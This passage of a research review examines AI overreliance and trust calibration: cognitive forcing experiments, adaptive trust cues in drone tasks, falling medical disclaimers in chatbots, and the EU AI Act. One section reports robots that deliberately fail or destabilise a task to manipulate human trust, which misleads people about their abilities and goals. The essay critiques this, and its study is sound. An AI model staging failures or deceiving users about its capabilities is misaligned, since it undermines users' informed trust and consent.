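Recent studies have moved from tasks with fixed options to writing tasks, where a draft may be good in some places and bad in others. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft.

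Before giving their final judgment, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues counted missing an error as overreliance and wrongly rejecting a sound plan or draft as underreliance.

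People prompted to look for assumptions overrelied significantly less than those prompted to consider what might go wrong. But no forcing group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment gives little evidence that either prompt is better than none. There were no significant differences in underreliance.

The analysis of accuracy is also inconsistent. In the raw figures, people who looked for assumptions judged the AI's work most accurately, but in a model that adjusts for individual differences, they did worse than the control group. The model also reverses the results for the tasks, so that flawed drafts appear easier to judge than sound ones. A variable coded backwards would explain both reversals. If that is what happened, the adjusted results would favor looking for assumptions.

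Forcing did not seem especially unpopular here. The groups reported similar workloads. Ghosh and colleagues also separately interviewed 12 people who had tried both prompts, and only one preferred having no prompt. But they were in a paid study with an interviewer present, and might feel differently about a prompt that appeared every day at work.

#### Friction in chatbots

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people try six chatbots that were deliberately awkward to use. One required prompts of at least 20 words, another made users draft their own response before it replied, and a third blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at once. All six increased workload and the time people took, but also made people feel the finished text was more their own.

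The extra effort helped when people put it into the writing but hindered them when it went into managing the interface. Chen and Gero had already dropped long delays from their designs because a lockout seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. They measured workload, time, ownership and memory, but not whether people accepted right or wrong output, so a greater sense of ownership may not mean that people caught more errors.

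Making people stop to think may not be enough. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports that people who overrelied on a chatbot sometimes hesitated and asked it follow-up questions but still adopted its answer. Too many interruptions may also increase overreliance. *Who Does What*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give language models, notes that some research has found more uncritical acceptance with cognitive forcing, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

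#### Evidence one click away

If people don't check advice because it takes effort, designers can also make checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind the verdict with one click, without leaving the page. They overwhelmingly named this evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. By contrast, participants in the study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues seldom opened their chatbot's sources.

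This fits the cost-benefit account, but other differences between the experiments could also explain it. Warren and colleagues recorded how often people used the AI's verdict when it was right and when it was wrong. But everyone had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much easy access to it changed either rate. People with less trust in the AI tended to rely more on the evidence, which suggests that trust still affects who bothers to check.

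#### Showing people an AI's values

A lighter intervention comes before the task and doesn't interrupt it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment with 149 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote two short texts, such as a description of a favorite food, while GPT-4o offered to complete their sentences. Some first saw a chart of the AI's "values", based on its answers to 15 questions from an international survey on topics such as family, religion and trust.

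| | Share of the text written by the AI |
|---|---|
| No chart | 36% |
| Chart only | 24% |
| All three groups that saw a chart, compared with no chart | 20% lower on average |

The other two groups answered the survey questions before seeing the chart, and one of them saw their answers beside the AI's. Only the group that saw the chart without first answering the questions relied significantly less on the AI.

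The no-chart group also differed from that group in having answered the 15 questions before writing. Perhaps the survey tired people and led them to accept more suggestions. If so, the chart would explain less of the difference between the groups. The statistical test also treated each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Gao and colleagues wanted people to write in their own words, and less AI text is a reasonable measure of that. It doesn't show whether people relied on the AI more appropriately, because the suggestions were not right or wrong and most were neutral with respect to the values in the chart. The researchers also did not measure trust, so the chart may have lowered it or just reminded people to write for themselves.

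### Whether lower reliance counts as dampening

An interface that reduces reliance but leaves trust unchanged has not dampened trust in the strict sense, although Huang and Li count cognitive forcing as dampening. Raees and Papangelis note that some researchers treat following advice as "demonstrated trust". Under that definition, any fall in reliance is a fall in trust.

Excessive trust in a system and failure to check its output are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Suppose a woman correctly believes that a translation program gets one sentence in 20 wrong. She sends casual emails without checking them, because a mistake would do little harm. When she translates a contract, she may need a prompt to check it, but she doesn't need a lower opinion of the program. Persuading her that it gets one sentence in five wrong might make her check the contract, but it would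 give her a false belief and might make her stop using the program for emails.

In the cost-benefit account, someone who believes that the program never makes mistakes has a *p* of zero, so checking has no expected benefit, however easy it is. A pause gives that person time to check but no reason to do so. They need to learn that the program can be wrong, and trust dampening is meant to teach them that.

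Cognitive forcing may sometimes lower trust too. People who decide before seeing the AI's advice can notice when it disagrees with them, and may trust it less if they are confident in their own answer. But if an interface changes what people do without lowering their trust, their old habits may return once the interruption is gone. Buçinca and colleagues gave each participant two versions of the interface, one after the other, but did not report whether people who started with a forcing design remained more careful with the second.

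## Systems that lower trust only when it is too high

Showing a warning or forcing a pause with every piece of advice also affects people whose trust is already about right. An adaptive system is designed to avoid this, but it must first identify who trusts the machine too much.

### Comparing the person with the machine

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, devised such a method for tasks that either a person or a machine can do. Let *m* be the machine's actual chance of success and *h* the person's. Let *m′* and *h′* be the person's own estimates of these chances. Someone who overtrusts or undertrusts the machine has ranked the two the wrong way round:

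- Overtrust: *m′* > *h′*, although *h* > *m*
- Undertrust: *m′* < *h′*, although *h* < *m*

Software can infer whether *m′* or *h′* is larger from the person's choices, though it can't observe either value. Someone who leaves a task to the machine presumably thinks the machine is more likely to succeed. The designers have to work out themselves whether *m* or *h* is larger.

Suppose a drone's software looks for potholes in pictures of a road and is right 90% of the time in good weather, while a person inspecting the same pictures is right 75% of the time. The person sensibly leaves the job to the software. Then a storm blurs the pictures, and the software's accuracy falls to 50% while the person's stays at 75%. If the person still believes the software is 90% accurate, they will keep using it, and each of these choices counts as overtrust. The method shows a cue only after two such choices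 within three inspections. If the person then lowers their estimate to 60%, they will start inspecting by eye and get an average of 4.5 of the next six pictures right instead of 3. Once the storm has passed, anyone who keeps inspecting by eye is undertrusting the software, and the method can show a cue for that too.

This definition is narrower than the usual one. A person who thinks the software is right 99% of the time in good weather overestimates it, but the method does not intervene because leaving the job to the software is still the better choice. The method can also get the cause wrong. Someone who correctly rates the software's chances at 50% in the storm but their own at 40% will also leave the job to it. Their mistake is underestimating themselves, and lowering their trust in the software would make their estimate of it less accurate.

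### The drone experiments

To test the method, Okamura and Yamada had people inspect a simulated road with a drone. At each checkpoint, participants chose between automatic and manual inspection. The weather was good for six checkpoints, and then a thunderstorm cut the software's accuracy from 90% to 50%. Everyone could see a gauge of the software's current reliability. Four of the five groups also got a cue when the method detected overtrust. For one group, the cue was the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea."

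| Cue | Chose manual in good weather | Chose manual in the storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Sentence | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without a cue hardly reacted to the storm, even though they could hear it and the gauge had dropped. During the storm, only the group that saw the sentence chose manual inspection significantly more often than the group without a cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the sentence worked best because it referred to the participant's choice, while the other cues only signaled caution.

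The five groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the sentence group's gain is about what one would expect from more inspection by eye. People who inspected by eye in the storm were right 86% of the time, and the software was right half the time. Someone who inspected 22% of the pictures by eye and left the rest to the software would score about 58%, and someone who inspected 63% would score about 73%. Both figures are close to the actual results. A more serious weakness is that the analysis excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they flew the drone off course, which left 18 to 29 people in each group.

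Okamura and Yamada did not ask participants how much they trusted the drone. Automatic inspection was also faster, so some people may have chosen it to save time. To account for such motives, they propose multiplying *h* by a factor below 1 for someone who would rather not do the job. With a factor of 0.6, the person's 75% would count as 45%, and choosing the software in the storm would no longer count as overtrust.

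#### Changes in both directions

*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) describes in detail a second experiment, with 70 people, that covered undertrust as well. The weather changed twice, and the same sentence appeared whenever the method detected overtrust or undertrust. The table shows how often people chose manual inspection.

| | First eight checkpoints | Next eight | Last eight |
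|---|---|---|---|
| **Good, bad, good weather** | | | |
| No cue | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Cue | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| **Bad, good, bad weather** | | | |
| No cue | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Cue | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The first pair of rows is the best evidence that adaptive cues can avoid reducing useful reliance. People who got cues used the software much less in the storm, but in the final stretch they used it as much as people who had never seen a cue. A general warning might have left them suspicious of the software in good weather too.

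Okamura and Yamada summarize this experiment in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* and conclude that the cue helped with both overtrust and undertrust. The evidence on undertrust is weaker. When bad weather turned good, people with cues cut their manual inspections from 45% to 22%, which was statistically significant, and people without cues cut theirs from 46% to 32%, which was not. But the analysis didn't compare the groups directly, and with only 14 and 21 people in them, the difference between 22% and 32% could easily be due to chance. Undertrust also did little harm in this task, because in good weather people inspecting manually were right about 83% of the time, compared with 88% for the software.

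Okamura's third experiment was better suited to studying undertrust. 32 people kept a drone on a winding course and could take over from its autopilot at any moment. In the first stretch of good weather, when the autopilot flew better than they did, the group without cues flew manually 67% of the time and the group with cues 51%. The group without cues strayed an average of 3.5 meters from the center of the course, compared with 2.4 meters for the group with cues and 2.7 meters for the autopilot by itself. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .06). Many participants said they took over because the drone seemed about to leave the course, so what they saw it do may have influenced them more than the reliability gauge.

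### Arguments that depend on the user's trust

None of the drone experiments had a group that saw a cue on every inspection, so they can't show how much the timing of the cues mattered. *Adjust for Trust*, by Srinivasan and Thomason, includes such a comparison. University graduates answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four diagnoses. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, answered again and then learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each condition had 30 graduates or 20 doctors. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version of the science task where it overstated its confidence.

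Trust was closely related to the mistakes people made. When doctors' trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

In the adaptive version, after a trust rating of 9 or 10, the AI's next answer came with a reason it might be wrong, such as a symptom that didn't quite fit. After a rating of 4 or lower, it came with an argument for the answer. When trust was high, the counterarguments reduced overreliance by 10–23% across the three settings and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. The combined rate of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19–36%, so in at least one setting people must also have accepted more of the correct advice. When trust was low, the supporting arguments reduced underreliance by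 13–31% and improved accuracy by 10–19%.

Showing the arguments with every answer worked less well. Doctors were less accurate when they always saw supporting arguments. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counterarguments than when they saw no arguments. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine counterarguments less closely when they see them every time.

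The counterarguments helped both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. This is surprising because they appeared in both cases, so their presence did not signal uncertainty. GPT-4o had written one in advance for every option, including the correct one. They may have helped by pointing out details that people could check against the question. A ten-second pause, which added no information, also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

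Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science task with 60 people and a real language model, Llama 3.1, which could make its own mistakes.

| | Ordinary advice | Arguments matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, but compared only the moments when trust was very high or very low. The arguments may have changed who reached those moments, which would make the groups less comparable. For instance, if counterarguments made the more careful participants lower their ratings, the remaining high ratings would come from different kinds of people in the two groups. Some people also contributed many more of these moments than others. When the researchers averaged by person instead,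 most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough decisions to count.

The method also responds to high trust, which is not necessarily overtrust. If an AI is right 97% of the time, users could reasonably rate their trust at 9 or 10. They would then see a counterargument with nearly every answer, and the method would again amount to a disclaimer. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that later systems compare trust with the AI's actual accuracy, as Okamura and Yamada's method does.

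### Estimating trust and accuracy outside the laboratory

Srinivasan and Thomason's participants reported their trust after every problem. People using an ordinary product would probably find this tiresome, so the researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of the interaction. One of their five formulas updates a score *T* after each answer:

new *T* = *r* × (1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − *r*) × old *T*

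If *r* is 0.2 and the score starts at zero, three right answers raise it to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49, and a mistake then lowers it to 0.19. Trust plausibly behaves this way, but the estimates were poor. In sessions held out for testing, the five methods' correlations with reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. None scored above about 0.5 on F1 for detecting high or low trust. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of relevant moments that are caught. A detector that caught half of the moments of high trust, and was wrong in half of its alarms, would score 0.5. The formula also requires a record of whether each answer was right, which chatbots seldom have.

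Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tracked users' trust and its own trustworthiness during conversations about hiring, finance and law. It estimated trust mainly from whether people accepted its answers. Its starting estimate of its own trustworthiness was the language model's score on a general knowledge test, 0.925 out of 1. The 15 participants' trust started at an average of 0.66, so the chatbot classed all of them as undertrusting before the conversations began. A high score on a general test is a poor guide to how well a model will assess evidence in an employment dispute.

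With the thresholds the researchers had chosen, the chatbot would also have intervened far too often, at 103 of the 144 recorded steps. When it detected overtrust and showed only a fixed reminder to verify the output, its estimate of the person's trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. A researcher in the background decided when the chatbot had done well or badly, so these figures are better evidence of how hard such a system is to build than of how people respond to one.

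Misjudging the machine's accuracy can be worse than misjudging the person's trust. Suppose the drone's software doesn't detect the storm and still rates its accuracy at 90%. People who have noticed the blurred pictures and switched to manual inspection will seem to undertrust it, and the cue will prompt them to switch back. An ordinary disclaimer wouldn't do this. The risk is realistic with language models, which tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. Okamura and Yamada knew when their software was unreliable because they had programmed the storm. For real systems, they propose calculating reliability from the machine's sensors and algorithms, and measuring people's abilities in practice runs. But an average from practice runs may be wrong for a user who is much better or worse than the rest.

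### Robots that act to change trust

A robot can also try to influence trust through its behavior. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) programmed a robot arm to work with a person to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team gained 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team lost 4 points if the robot dropped the can, 9 for the glass and none for a bottle. Anything the person moved scored zero.

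The robot planned its actions with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for making decisions when something important is hidden, in this case the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues used the choices and ratings of 222 people online to estimate how trust rises after a success and falls after a failure, and how it affects the decision to step in. In their model, a person lets the robot continue with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*V*), where *V* is the number of points the person expects from letting it continue.

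Someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of moving the glass safely expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points from letting it try, and the model gives an 86% chance that they let it. If they lower their estimate to 60%, they expect −1.8 points, and the chance that they let it try falls to 14%. If the robot will actually drop the glass nine times out of ten, letting it try loses 7.8 points on average, so lowering the person's estimate from 90% to 60% would save the team about 5.6 points.

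When Chen and colleagues gave the simulated robot this 90% failure rate and allowed it to fail on purpose, it adopted a strategy that nobody had explicitly programmed. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would step in. If they did, their trust was probably already low, and the robot went on to the glass. If they let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that they would step in when it reached for the glass.

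Chen and colleagues tested deliberate failure only in simulation. In their experiments with people, 201 online and 20 with a real robot, the robot always succeeded, and it built trust by moving the bottles before the glass. For the simulation, they reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points, so the robot gave up little by failing on purpose. The strategy that included deliberate failure averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximize trust. This shows that more trust isn't always better, but not how much the deliberate failures contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with a robot that pursued the same points but could not fail on purpose. Such a robot might do nearly as well by reaching for the glass first, before it has earned any trust.

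#### A robot that unbalanced a pendulum

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, tested a related idea on only ten people. Participants used a keyboard to keep a simulated pendulum balanced on a moving cart, with help from a robot. In one version, the robot always tried to steady the pendulum. In the other, it pushed the pendulum off balance at the start so that the person would take over.

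With the second robot, participants did more of the balancing themselves, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They also misread the robot's goal. Their agreement that it aimed to keep the pendulum upright was 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the helpful robot. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well. Their reading of the second robot was partly right, because one of the statements behind the agreement scores was that the robot had a different objective from theirs, and it did have the additional objective of getting them involved.

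By trust, Losey and Sadigh mean a person's assumption that a robot simply pursues its goal and isn't trying to influence anyone. They did not measure trust in the robot's abilities. In their example of how a robot could exploit this assumption, a robot and a person set a table. The robot could easily carry two plates but brings only one, so the person concludes that carrying plates is hard for it and brings the rest. In one version of the calculation, a person who suspects a trick leaves the work to the robot and scores 4 points, while a trusting person scores 2. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8.

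### The ethics of staged failure

Dropping a bottle on purpose may be well meant, but it deceives the person about what the robot can do. Chen and colleagues' robot is good with bottles and bad with glasses, but its staged failures suggest that it is bad with everything. The person may move the glass but then start moving the bottles too, and so lose the useful reliance that adaptive systems are supposed to preserve. If people discover the deception, they may also mistake a real failure for a staged one. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, which would become less likely the more often robots did so.

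Srinivasan and Thomason reject misrepresenting an AI's beliefs to manipulate users, and want designers to tell people when a system is modeling their trust. One of their own interventions seems at odds with this. When trust was low, it showed some participants a message that the AI was thinking, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't reduce underreliance.

One argument for staged failure is that words often don't work. Trained drivers still crashed on the Volvo test track, and a harmless failure beforehand might have been more convincing. Jelínek and Fischer likewise list a trust violation as a possible way to regulate trust. Chen and colleagues' robot arm also couldn't speak, so it could communicate only through its actions. Losey and Sadigh see the most promising use in rehabilitation, where robots often help too much. A stroke patient who lets the robot move their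 arm gets little exercise, so a robot that sometimes stops helping could serve the patient's own goal.

These arguments don't all require deception. A robot that can speak or display text could truthfully tell the person that it often drops glasses, without lowering their trust in its handling of bottles. If people must experience failures before their trust falls, they can agree to this in advance. A patient can consent to a robot that will sometimes let go, without knowing when. Staged failures made the engineering students in Berlin more watchful even though they knew their aid might fail. If someone hasn't agreed, a staged failure is easiest to justify when it is harmless, the danger it prevents is serious, and a plain warning hasn't worked.

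## Why developers do little to lower users' trust

Most of the methods described so far reach users only if the company that makes the system builds them in. Chatbot developers have largely dropped warnings from answers to health questions, even though a one-sentence warning is very easy to add. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from about one in four for a model released in 2022 to about one in a hundred for models released in 2025.

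### The decline of medical disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues collected 500 health questions that people often type into search engines, 100 each on emergencies, medicines, mental health, test results, and symptoms and treatment. They also collected 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, which they submitted with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" In early 2025 they gave the models each question and image three times.

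An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

| Year of release | Answers to health questions with a disclaimer | Rates for individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
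| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, others close to zero |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 zero |

The yearly figures appear to be simple averages across models, so a single Google model accounts for most of the 2024 figure. Without that model, the 2024 average would be about 1.3%. Developers other than Google had therefore nearly stopped including disclaimers by 2024, a year earlier than the averages suggest.

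Google was also the exception on images. In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only with skin images, 3.1% of the time. The paper gives the 2025 average for images as 1.05%, down from 19.6% in 2023, but the simple average of its figures for the four models is about 10%. The change is clearer at OpenAI, where the May 2024 version of GPT-4o included a disclaimer with 11.7% of mammograms, the August version with 1.7% and the November version with none.

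These figures cover only what the models wrote. Sharma and colleagues used the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), not the consumer apps, so they did not count the fixed line that ChatGPT displays. The apps may also give a model extra instructions that change its answers.

### Evidence from 2026

Studies published in 2026 found anything from no disclaimers to disclaimers in nearly every answer. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten newer chatbots on low back pain. The chatbots included a health disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every answer to a written question and in none of their five answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested older models on children's hip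 X-rays, and GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues had found few or none in GPT-4o's answers about mammograms. The subject and wording of a question, and what researchers count as a disclaimer, seem to matter at least as much as the model's age.

Google puts the health disclaimer for its AI search summaries where many people won't see it. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that users had to click "Show more" and read to the end of a summary to find the disclaimer, which was in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this, but replied that the text of the summaries often recommends seeking medical attention when appropriate.

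Other companies have said little. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), when a reporter asked about chatbots' weaknesses on medical questions, Anthropic replied that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI and that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted medical decisions. OpenAI and Google declined to comment, and DeepSeek and xAI did not respond.

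### Possible explanations

Companies don't publish the design decisions behind these changes, so Sharma and colleagues could not say what caused the decline. Some of the proposed explanations have much more evidence than others.

#### Improved accuracy

Some data support this explanation. Among the models that Sharma and colleagues tested on images, the more accurate ones included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But accuracy improved over the same years that disclaimers disappeared, so anything else that changed in those years could produce this correlation.

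Errors can still be common after accuracy improves. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* (2026) reports safety concerns in 6 of 40 answers from ChatGPT, 8 from Claude, 17 from Copilot and 25 from Gemini. Developers may have dropped disclaimers because their models had improved, but the models may not have improved enough to make disclaimers unnecessary.

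#### Ratings that reward confident answers

Training may have removed disclaimers from chatbots' answers without any developer deciding to remove them. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of answers. Suppose raters prefer the version of an answer without a disclaimer 55% of the time. A program that learns to predict their ratings will score that version slightly higher, and a chatbot that learns to maximize the score may leave the disclaimer out nearly every time.

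Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a related risk for AI agents, which work in many steps and ask for approval along the way. Tired users approve plans that read smoothly. If developers count those approvals as success, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. The feedback loop between approvals and training is a hypothesis, and applying it to medical disclaimers is a further inference. A direct test would compare ratings of the same medical answers with and without a disclaimer.

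#### Competition for users

Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human–AI interaction at MIT, suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users. "It's increasing the usage," he told O'Donnell for *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. This is his inference, not a measurement of usage.

AI companies compete closely in health products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and Anthropic followed with Claude for Healthcare four days later, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Expressing doubt can also make people use a company's product somewhat less. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to depend on the search engine in future than those who saw impersonal hedges.

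Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and competition between developers ranked among the five most severe. But the experts were rating the danger that companies and states will rush out unsafe systems, and a missing disclaimer is at most a minor example of this. Competition can't explain why Google kept disclaimers on many medical images when its rivals had dropped them, since Google was competing for the same users.

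#### Dislike of friction

People who used Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs found them more complex, although the designs did not significantly reduce their wish to use the system. This added complexity may help explain why few chatbots make users wait for an answer or give their own first. It explains the loss of disclaimers less well, because a sentence at the end of an answer doesn't block or delay users.

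#### Annoyance at repeated warnings

Someone who asks a chatbot ten follow-up questions about a rash may not want to be told each time that it isn't a doctor. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users of AI agents report "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying attention to what they approve. But those users have to respond to each request, whereas a chatbot user can ignore a disclaimer.

The pattern of the decline also counts against this explanation. Sharma and colleagues submitted each question by itself, as if it opened a conversation. A developer who only wanted to avoid repetition could have kept the disclaimer in the first reply and left it out of later ones.

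#### Reliance on terms of use

Anthropic's reply is evidence that at least one company treats its usage policy as part of the answer to concerns about medical advice, but it doesn't show that the policy led Anthropic to include fewer disclaimers. A policy that calls for professional review is a better safeguard in a hospital than for a patient alone at home, who has no professional to review the advice and may never have read the policy.

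Pataranutaporn objects that when companies leave users to judge the advice, they free themselves of the obligation to get it right. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### The case for dropping the disclaimer

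Telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance is more useful than explaining that a chatbot is not a doctor, but Sharma and colleagues would have counted an answer that only said to call an ambulance as having no disclaimer.

By a broader measure, chatbots were cautious. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms got worse, and fewer than 1% contained neither a referral nor a disclaimer. The advice also depended on the case. The models told people to see a professional in 156 of the 160 answers to the most urgent questions, and only 15 of their 213 *urgent* referrals went to people with minor complaints. (GPT-4o did the rating, and its agreement with doctors was moderate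 to substantial.)

The old disclaimers were also a poor guide to which answers were risky. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions, where a mistake can be just as serious. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a study of ten invented eye emergencies, found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful. If disclaimers don't track risk, users lose little information when they disappear. There is little evidence that general disclaimers make people more selective about which answers they trust, and they may put some people off correct advice.

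This is a good argument for replacing disclaimers with referrals that fit the case, but it is less convincing where referrals are missing or indiscriminate. In the orthodontic study, 16 of Copilot's answers and 15 of Gemini's raised safety concerns because they didn't refer people for an examination they needed. In Reis and colleagues' study, the models told people to see a professional in at least 57% of answers to the least urgent questions, which could waste appointments and teach users to ignore the advice.

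A referral also gives people no guidance on how far to trust the answer in the meantime. Someone waiting two weeks for an appointment still has to decide whether to take the tablets the chatbot suggested. Disclaimers on images did vary somewhat with risk. GPT-4 Turbo included one with 34% of mammograms overall but 52% of those most suggestive of cancer, where false reassurance would do the most harm.

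### What the EU AI Act requires

No consistent, enforceable rule across countries requires chatbots to include medical disclaimers, according to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, which draws on the published version of Sharma and colleagues' paper. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a law on overreliance, but it covers a limited set of systems.

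Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. The company that develops the system, called the provider, must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The Act calls this tendency automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

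The Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people from biometric data, such as faces, before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The requirement changes the decision process directly, whatever the two people think of the system.

Article 13 covers the instructions that providers give to deployers, the organizations that use the systems. The instructions must describe what the system can and cannot do, how accurate it is, and any known circumstances that could affect its accuracy. A deployer could use this information to write specific warnings, but the person who reviews the system's output may never see the instructions.

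#### Later dates and narrower duties

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as education and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

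Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. The European Parliament and Council also softened the Act's rule on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them learn about it.

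Even then, most systems will remain outside Article 14. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to count as high-risk. A general chatbot probably doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about their health. Providers can also decide for themselves that a system in a listed area is exempt, for instance because it is not meant to influence a human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that reviewers may over-rely on such a system anyway.

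#### A law about one kind of error

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only one, and it does not mention underreliance.

A provider might therefore comply by making a system express more doubt than is warranted. Overseers would then reject more of its output, both correct and incorrect. The extra mistakes would harm the organization that uses the system and the people it makes decisions about, such as an applicant whom the software had correctly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk deliberately, because they prefer human errors to errors that shift power to machines.

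The Act also places the explicit duty on the provider, although the deployer causes much of the problem. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer, such as a hospital or a government office, decides how many cases each reviewer handles per hour. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, since the Act separately requires them to choose and support competent overseers.

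### What liability and consumer law add

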